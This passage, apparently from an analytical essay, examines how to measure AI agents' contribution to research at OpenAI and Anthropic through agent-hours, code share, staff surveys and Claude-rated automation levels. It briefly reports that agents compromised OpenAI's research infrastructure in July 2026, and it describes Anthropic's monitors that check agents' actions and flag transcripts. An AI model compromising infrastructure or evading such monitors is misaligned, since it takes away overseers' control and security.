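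Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An intervention could be a quick answer to a question or a correction after an agent had spent an hour on the wrong approach, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two. Both take a researcher's attention, so part of the human workday in the 3.1 ratio is spent making the agents' hours useful. Adding the agents' hours to an unchanged human workday would therefore count some effort twice.

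These results also help to interpret OpenAI's announcement that it now has an "automated research intern". Its goal was to have, by September 2026, a system that could complete clearly specified pieces of research while people directed it, even when the work would keep an experienced researcher busy for several days. A system that needs frequent intervention could still meet this definition, which allows for human direction. The published data on interventions cover much shorter tasks, so they don't show how much direction the system needs on a task lasting several days.

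### The jump in July and August

OpenAI's $600 median comes from an unusual few weeks. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. His guess is plausible. If the new model cost more per token, spending at list price would have risen even if employees' usage had not changed.

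It would also make the prices unclear, because OpenAI was only beginning to release Astra when it published the figures in early September, so the model had no list price in mid-August. OpenAI could have applied the release price afterwards or used an older model's price. It doesn't say which, and the choice could change the median considerably.

Running time helps here because it doesn't depend on the price of a token. Agents ran for slightly less than one agent-workday per human workday before June and for 3.1 in mid-August, roughly a threefold increase. Median spend rose fourfold over much the same period, from about $150 to $600. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a total and the other a median, but it suggests that staff ran agents for much longer and that higher prices explain only part of the rise in spending. A better model could also be a reason for the longer hours,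 since people will leave an agent running for longer if they trust it more.

OpenAI's research was also heavily disrupted at the time. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It then restored the service with tight restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Computing power used for this training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

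This could have increased agent use in two ways. Rebuilding workflows mostly means writing and testing software, which was already the staff's main use of agents. The pause may also have freed chips that could run agents. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the idle computing power went to agents, but it shows how quickly its researchers find other uses for chips. On 7 August it required Astra to run in more secure environments, and over the following week the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

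The August restrictions are also a small problem for Willison's explanation. If access to Astra caused the whole rise, one might expect spending to fall, or at least level off, when OpenAI restricted the model, but the median kept rising. Perhaps the rules covered training and experiments but not coding agents, or perhaps the agents ran in the secure environments. Outsiders can't tell without a breakdown of tokens by model.

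The disruption also makes OpenAI's data on experiments harder to interpret. Despite the restrictions, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This may be because researchers moved to smaller models, which let them run more experiments on the same chips. The measure counts a ten-minute test and a week-long training run equally. It also excludes anyone who ran no experiments, so it can rise when occasional experimenters stop.

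The growth in OpenAI's computing power over the same period is still the main difficulty in interpreting the longer trend. To separate the effect of more computing power from that of the agents, an analyst would need to know how many experiments a researcher ran per available chip and how many experiments agents launched. OpenAI publishes neither, and it warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as the individual activities it measured. As agents take over the easily automated tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which then limit the pace.

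### Anthropic's coding logs from 2025

Anthropic published usage data earlier than OpenAI, but of a different kind. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's engineers and researchers used its coding agent, Claude Code, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its best models. Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed input from a person rose from about 10 to about 20. Work on new features grew from 14% to 37% of use, and designing and planning code from 1% to 10%. Most of these figures are shares, so they show that people gave Claude Code more ambitious work, but not how much work they gave it.

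Anthropic's 10% for planning and the minimal fraction that OpenAI found a year later, with much better models, probably measure different things. Anthropic's category covers planning code, which would mostly fall under design in Epoch AI's taxonomy, while OpenAI was describing high-level planning. OpenAI also measured planning as a share of output tokens, which gives a lower figure than a share of requests would. So the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's staff trusted agents with more decisions.

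Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", minor problems such as messy code that staff said they would usually put off. This matters when analysts convert agent work into human work, because these fixes add to the work done without saving time that staff would have spent on them. The fixes may be valuable later if tidier code makes the next project easier, but usage logs would not record that benefit.

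### Anthropic's agents and compute in 2026

In a disclosure on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform alone, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary of the disclosure on a Korean developers' forum. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month.

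If both numbers describe the same agents, each one averaged a decision about every 80 seconds. Steinberger's agents sent a request every 34 seconds. The comparison is crude because a decision and a request may not be the same thing, and the billion may include agents on other platforms. But it suggests that many of the 30,000 were working, not idle.

Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents can't be converted into agent-workdays per employee, the measure that OpenAI reported, because it is unclear whether the count includes sub-agents and whether it is a typical level or a peak. Wheatley notes that agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. If Anthropic counts these, the total could come from a thousand employees each running one agent with 29 sub-agents, or from a much larger number of people with a few agents each.

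Anthropic gathered these numbers to show how it supervises agents. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and it blocked about 0.002% of them in August. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Any of this checking that a model does is also internal inference, and it grows with the number of agents. If a company logged it together with the agents' own work, its recorded research input would rise when it tightened supervision, even if its researchers had requested no additional work.

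Anthropic examined one week, 13 to 20 July, and found that about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety. One week is a short sample, and safety's share would be lower in a week when a large training run was using many of the chips than in a week between runs. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the effort that goes into safety.

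Accounts of the disclosure differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. PyTorchKR gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-led work. If the second version is correct, the figure comes much closer to measuring agent use.

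PyTorchKR's version is more likely. It appeared the day after the disclosure, in a detailed summary that lists the 12% beside the 6% as part of a measure of safety's share, whereas EconoTimes published a short item five weeks later. If PyTorchKR is right, safety research used 12% of the compute for AI-led work and 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute overall. Safety research within AI-led work can't use more compute than all safety research, so AI-led work used at most about half of the total.

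Even on EconoTimes' reading, the 12% would not measure staff use of agents. Compute for AI-led research presumably includes the experiments that agents launch. It would also exclude inference for work that people lead with an agent's help, and more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work involves at least collaboration with Claude.

None of these accounts reports staff use of agents separately. Anthropic's published split is by research purpose, so the tokens an employee uses to have Claude debug a safety experiment presumably count toward the 6%, and those used to debug training code toward the other 94%. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would at least record internal inference as a separate type of workload.

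Anthropic may need the missing figure for its own proposals. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as one way to control the pace of AI development. A company can't enforce such a limit, or prove to others that it is complying, without measuring how much compute its agents use.

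## What the share of code written by AI shows

AI companies were telling the public how much of their code AI writes long before the disclosures of September 2026. A company's *code share* is the percentage of its new code that AI wrote. At Anthropic, it rose from almost nothing to more than 90% in under two years. Code share is a poor measure of how heavily a company's staff use agents, partly because the percentage depends on how the company counts and partly because agents do a lot of work that isn't writing code.

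### The published figures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude was writing "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase". Merging means adding a finished change to the code that a company's staff share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to list its shares, credits Claude with more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

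Both documents also report code per engineer. In the essay, lines merged per engineer per day stay flat from 2021 to 2024, start to climb in 2025 and reach eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the previous two quarters as 2.5 and 5.8 times the earlier level. For the third quarter, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the updated prospectus, which puts average daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

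| Period | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | About 1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | More than 80% (May) | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 90% (September) | More than 45 |

Code per engineer grew 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold in the two previous quarters, but at least 5.6-fold in this one. Better models may be the reason, but the wording of the measure also changed. The essay's chart divides merged code by "active contributors", meaning anyone who had authored code in the past twelve months. The prospectus refers to code contributed per engineer and, as Montoro points out, doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If Anthropic counted code by salespeople in the total but divided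 it only by the number of engineers, the figure would rise whenever more salespeople took up coding. The 8 and the 45 may therefore not be comparable.

In October 2024, Google said on an earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. On later calls it put the share at well over 30% in April 2025 and about 50% by early 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that individual OpenAI engineers said AI wrote all of their code, and that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code for more than two months. Four months later, Anthropic put the company-wide share at "more than 80%", so what the most enthusiastic users say about their own work is a poor guide to the average.

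### What goes into the percentage

Anthropic's leaders had for some time put the share of code written by AI at 90% or more before the essay put it at 80%. Anthropic explains that the higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged to production that its software can trace to Claude. The tracing is incomplete, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generated automatically.

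These gaps seem large. If an engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. With 45 times the code and a 90% share, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are surely not typing more than four times as much code as before. For the remainder to be no bigger than the 2024 total, Claude's share would have to be at least 87.5% in the second quarter and about 98% in the third, assuming the share and the volume count the same code.

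AI's share of code can differ greatly depending on whether lines or changes are counted. Suppose Claude writes one change of 900 lines and a person writes nine changes that total 100 lines. Claude's share is 90% by lines and 10% by changes. The share also depends on how edited code is credited. If Claude drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 30 of them, Claude's share is 70% when each line is credited to its last author and 100% when the whole change is credited to whoever started it.

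The choice of which code repositories to count matters especially at an AI company, where some teams use models to generate practice tasks for training other models. These tasks often consist of code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* excludes this output on the grounds that it is closer to training data than to work an employee would have done. A company that included it could report a share near 100% even if its engineers had not changed how they work.

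### The 90% forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

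Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, judged that autumn that the forecast was wrong, even on the generous reading that it applied only to Anthropic. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, Redwood concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the company average was more like 50%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone ran once, would bring the figure closer to 90%, but Redwood didn't think most listeners would take the forecast to mean that.

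If "the code" means everyone's code, the forecast missed by much more. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys isn't strong evidence, but the estimate would have to be very far off for the forecast to be right. In *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread about the forecast, one participant rejects lines of code as a measure altogether, since anyone can write a script that produces any number of them. Another replies that lines are still the natural way to measure an amount of code.

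Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast (December 2025 to June 2026). Later figures suggest that this was about right or slightly early. Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in month fourteen, though the count missed some of its lines, and its share of contributions was above 90% in month eighteen. Reaching 90% took two or three times as long as Amodei predicted, but he was right that it would happen soon.

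Redwood Research also argued that reaching 90% would mean less than people assumed. If engineers type as much as before and AI adds the rest, a 90% share means ten times as much code, but Redwood guessed that productivity would rise less than twofold. AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, which raises the share much more than it raises useful output. Staff at an AI company may also use the model as much as they can to learn how it behaves.

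The share can be high even when no extra code is written. Suppose an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code by hand. If Claude writes the same code and she spends one hour instructing it and checking the result, she finishes the day's work in five hours, 1.6 times as fast. The share of her code written by AI rises from zero to 100%.

One reader of Redwood's post objected that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so if AI writes 90% of the code and the gain is still below twofold, quality must have collapsed. He would have expected a gain of at least fourfold. But code can be well written and still not matter much, like the "papercut" fixes in Anthropic's 2025 logs. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody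 was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes were worth something to Anthropic, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time.

### From more code to faster researchers

Anthropic concedes in its essay that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa tried to estimate what the gain could be in terms of *researcher uplift*, where an uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. He assumes that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking and communicating, and that AI speeds up only the coding.

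If coding and a researcher's other work can't replace each other at all, each experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then run at most twice as many experiments, even if coding took no time, and those experiments would need twice as much code. In general, if coding used to take a fraction β of the time, useful code can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β).

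An eightfold rise is therefore impossible in this case, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Coding might have taken 87.5% of researchers' time, or AI might have made the other work four times faster as well, but neither seems likely. Two explanations remain, and both can be true. Researchers may have reorganised their work so that code replaces some of the rest, for example by testing five ideas instead of spending a day deciding which one is best. Much of the extra code may also be worth little.

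Kwa mostly pursues the first explanation. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for production that needs two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

With β at one half, eight times the code and no change in other work give an uplift of √8, or 2.83. A more general model adds a number σ for how easily code can replace other work. At zero it can't, σ = 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and higher values mean easier replacement. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, uplift U and growth in code M are:

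U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but at M = 8 uplift is about 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other work and code for only a small part of the day, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day and need only a modest speed-up to produce that much.

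Kwa notes that the two effects cancel almost exactly because 8 happens to be close to e², or 7.4. They don't cancel at 45. Putting the third-quarter figure into the same formulas gives a much wider range:

| σ | Coding speed-up if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 8 | Coding speed-up if M = 45 | Uplift if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 23 | 12.2 |

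So the newer and more dramatic figure is a weaker measure of researchers' speed than the old one. It also fits badly with Anthropic's other publications. The pace of AI progress depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the overall speed-up is roughly researcher uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power is unchanged. By this formula, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress 1.77 times, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. All three uplifts in the last column are higher than that. Yet in November 2026, according to Europa Press, Anthropic expected future models, not its current ones, to bring it to the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace. Anthropic's data on its own pace arrive late, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the more likely explanation is that an average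 line of code was worth much less in 2026 than in 2024.

Kwa takes that possibility seriously even for the eightfold figure. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines than a task needs. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, the ten developers who could be compared wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, a value near the middle of that range, leaves 4.4 times the code and an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that the extra lines explain more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output then tripled.

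He also infers the value of code from the time researchers choose to spend on it, which is the weakest assumption in his models. People may have an agent build something because it is fun or because everyone else is doing it. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics with a new method for one sanity check. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so people don't always know when a tool is worth their time.

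Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers, with 2.5 as his central estimate. If AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, his simple model would give an uplift of 3.2 instead of 2.83. He adds that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 in Kwa's simple model. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter who counts as a contributor.

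Rush's objection seems right to me as a matter of method, and the 45-fold figure strengthens it.

### Code and the use of agents

Code share is also limited as a measure of agent use because it can't go above 100%. If people keep writing the same amount of code and AI adds the rest, the share is 50% when total code has doubled, 90% when it has grown tenfold and 99% when it has grown a hundredfold. Between tenfold and hundredfold growth, staff could greatly increase their use of agents, but the share would rise by only nine percentage points.

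The volume of code has no upper limit, but it leaves out work that produces few or no lines. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another and, in about two hours, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag. The diagnosis would normally have taken two to three days, and the fix may have been one line. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, which involves processing a lot of text but adds no lines. A code count would also leave out most of the monitoring and technical help that OpenAI's agents provide.

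Code counts also include work unrelated to research. Anthropic's codebase contains products as well as training software, and an agent that redesigns a settings page may add more lines than one that improves a training method. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code and that its progress had not sped up significantly.

Anthropic has published one figure that is closer to an input. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio covers the whole company, so it isn't comparable with the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, and it presumably leaves out agents that run without a person in the session. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need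 half their working week to read everything their agents write. As agents produce more text than anyone can read, the amount of code they merge will depend increasingly on how much checking a company requires, so two companies with the same agent-hours could report very different amounts of code.

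## What staff surveys and work ratings show

An hour of an agent's time can replace a morning of a researcher's work or none at all, so analysts need to know how much human work an average agent-hour replaces before they can add agent-hours to staff hours. With this conversion rate, they could work out a company's *effective research labour*, which is the combined work of its researchers and agents, measured in human hours.

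Suppose a team with agents gets U times as much done as the same people would without AI, and its agents run for A hours for every hour a person works. Then:

human hours replaced per agent-hour = (U − 1) ÷ A

A can be measured from logs, and was 3.1 in OpenAI's research organisation in August 2026. If U were 1.5 there, each agent-hour would replace about 10 minutes of human work, and if U were 4, nearly an hour. Logs aren't enough to measure U, and most of the public evidence on it comes from estimates by Anthropic's own staff.

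### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It recruited participants through internal channels and by contacting people on different teams, so keen users of Claude may have been more likely to answer. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They estimated from memory that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

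Anthropic also asked its staff how Claude had changed the time they spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. On average, they reported a slight fall in time and a larger rise in output. But the answers about time split into two groups, and some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Many of them had to clean up or understand Claude's code, while others kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic doesn't know what people did with the time they saved.

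Employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. This extra work included dashboards, documentation and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. If they used Claude for 59% of their work, about 16% of their output was extra. If their total output rose by 50%, to 1.5 times its earlier level, removing the extra work leaves 1.26 times that level, a gain of about 26% on work they would have done anyway. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of work as a share of output.

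Company records give the 50% figure some support. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, they each merged 67% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per day. But a count of pull requests can rise for the same reasons as a count of lines of code, including extra work that isn't worth much.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. So in 2025, engineers usually spent some of their own time on the work they gave Claude.

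### The fourfold estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question was better worded than in 2025 because it told people to count only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

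The fourfold figure had already appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that nobody outside the company could tell what it meant. "Four times as productive" has several possible meanings:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** an uplift of 4 in Kwa's sense, which covers everything employees do, meetings included.
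- **Parallel labour acceleration:** AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills. Redwood considers this much less valuable than making everyone four times as fast.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding and half on other work. She still divides her time this way, but in her 20 hours of coding she and her agents now produce what would take her 140 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so her current work acceleration is 4, and she could honestly have answered "four" in Anthropic's poll. But without AI she would never have chosen to write that much code. In Kwa's simplest model, seven times the code with the same amount of other work gives a serial acceleration of √7, or about 2.6.

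The parallel version fits effective research labour best, because adding agents' work to people's work treats the agents as additional staff. Using a serial figure in the formula above makes the conversion rate too low.

Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview was a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the acceleration were really a factor of 4, AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast by its estimate, close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold. Redwood would then expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

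It also found a statement in the system card that is hard to reconcile with a serial acceleration of 4. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be 40 if the observed uplift were 4. Redwood puts the requirement at about 5 and says the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8. A tenth of either figure is less than 1, which would mean that AI was slowing Anthropic's staff down. If Anthropic was comparing only the gains above 1, Redwood's model implies an observed uplift of about 1.4, which is near Redwood's own guess.

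Anthropic's later statements also suggest that 4 was too high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Redwood's central estimate is that a serial acceleration of 4 would make research about 2.15 times as fast with no extra computing power. But other formulas that Redwood finds plausible give figures from 1.5 to 2.6, so an acceleration of 4 could still fit Anthropic's statement. Anthropic's August estimate may also have been too low, since METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

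### How well people judge their own speed

The best evidence that such estimates tend to be too high is METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers thought AI made them about 20% faster when it made them about 20% slower. They were experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Those developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the 50% gain they estimated in August 2025 would be no gain, and their fourfold estimate of March 2026 would fall to about 2.7. But there is no strong reason to expect the same error. Anthropic points out that its staff tend not to use Claude in the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large codebases that depend on unwritten knowledge. They prefer to give it work that is self-contained, easy to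 check or outside their expertise.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but METR's follow-up study could not measure the gain reliably. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Both kinds of selection make the gain look smaller than it is.

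The follow-up weakened the claim that AI slows experts down, but it did not show that people had become better at estimating AI's effect. It also exposed a practical obstacle to replacing surveys with experiments, because the people who gain most from agents are the least willing to work without them.

### A survey about replacing a junior researcher

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question comes closer to a conversion rate, because a yes would have meant that an agent-workday was worth at least a junior researcher's day. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this, and used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate research.

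METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, finds that the survey provides little evidence about the risk. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so it covered both respondents who saw a 45% chance and those who saw no chance at all. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up with people whose answers implied low risk. METR also found that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic counted this as a no.

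METR thinks the survey's framing could also have nudged people towards low answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Answers to the March poll are more likely to be too high, because people tend to overrate their own gains from AI. Averaging the two surveys would not cancel out these errors, because they covered different things.

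METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, mostly because the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. But it objected to the choice of question, because a company's research could speed up dramatically if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Agents would then be doing most of what researchers used to do, even though none could replace a whole researcher.

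For future surveys, METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and the option to answer with any percentage. Redwood would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means than an unbiased sample, and would prefer that an outside organisation run the survey. Redwood's advice seems more useful for the fourfold figure, because a larger sample of people who interpret uplift differently would still not give a usable U.

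### How Claude rated Anthropic's research work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that doesn't rely on employees' own sense of their productivity. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

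The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human intervention. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. "Leads" presumably means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By this rating, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

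The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) adds that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which helps to explain why Claude did the rating. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 15,000 tasks would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and few employees know how other teams do their work.

Claude might overstate its own contribution, and Soni mentions no comparison with human raters. In an earlier study, Anthropic tested a Claude judge for this kind of bias. It took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. The judge, a Claude model that could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred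 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not favour AI regardless of quality, but the study did not test ratings of how much of a task AI led. A better check would be for employees to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

The choice of records could also bias the rating. Agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, but researchers leave none when they settle a question in conversation. The July tasks also include some that staff took on only because agents had made them easy. If Anthropic used the same list to rate February, part of the rise would reflect new work rather than existing work handed over to agents.

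The meaning of the 26% also depends on how tasks are weighted. If it counts each of the 378 finest categories equally, Claude leads about 98 of them, but these could be the quickest and least important. Weighting by computing power could give a different share. Soni supports PyTorchKR's reading of Anthropic's 12% figure, but the limit this implies for AI-led work, about half of research compute, is too loose to show whether Claude leads the larger or smaller tasks.

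The rating is also not a substitute for U. If the 26% were a share of the time people would otherwise have spent, and supervision took no time, staff could get 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much done. Claude's help with the rest of the work would raise that figure, while supervision and unnecessary tasks would lower it.

The growth from under 1% to 26% can also exaggerate how much more work Claude did. Suppose Claude had to do 80% of a task to count as leading it, and its contribution to a quarter of all tasks rose from 70% to 85%. The share of tasks it led would rise from zero to 25%, though it did only about a fifth more of the work on those tasks. The rating is good evidence that people handed over more of the work during 2026, but weak evidence of how much faster the work went.

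### What a usable conversion rate would need

Checking results takes up a large part of the human time that agents require. Suppose a team's agents run for 100 hours in a week and finish tasks that would have taken people 80 hours, an apparent conversion rate of 0.8. If 27% of the work would not have happened otherwise, as Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025, the agents replaced only about 58 hours of human work. If people spent 15 hours giving instructions and checking results, the net saving was 43 hours, and the rate falls to 0.43. The extra work also has some value. If an hour of it was worth a quarter as much as an hour of ordinary work, the rate rises to about 0.49.

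Companies could measure the time people spend on agents, but much of that time doesn't look like checking. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees had turned to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing, which a timesheet might record as ordinary engineering. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. If a log counts the waiting as running time, A is too high, and an agent-hour looks less useful than it is.

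The value of the work is harder to measure, and for some tasks human hours are the wrong unit. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, and nobody knows how long a person would need to match that, or whether a person could. When researchers were already choosing well what to try next, the models' suggestions were usually no better. A single rate for converting agents' work into human hours would average over both kinds of work and would change whenever staff gave their agents a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stayed the same.

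Wilmers and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following the same employees over time, and they find that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This rise can't be explained by the most productive people adopting the tools first. But the employees were also gaining experience, and they may have picked up new tools when they had a lot to do.

A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which teams get a new internal model first, then comparing how much work teams with and without it finish over the next few weeks and how long they spend checking AI output. Everyone would still have the older model, so fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's follow-up. The comparison would measure what the new model adds over the old one, not what AI adds over working without it. But a company that repeated it with each new model could track how the value of an agent-hour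 changes.

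## What outsiders can estimate from compute and financial data

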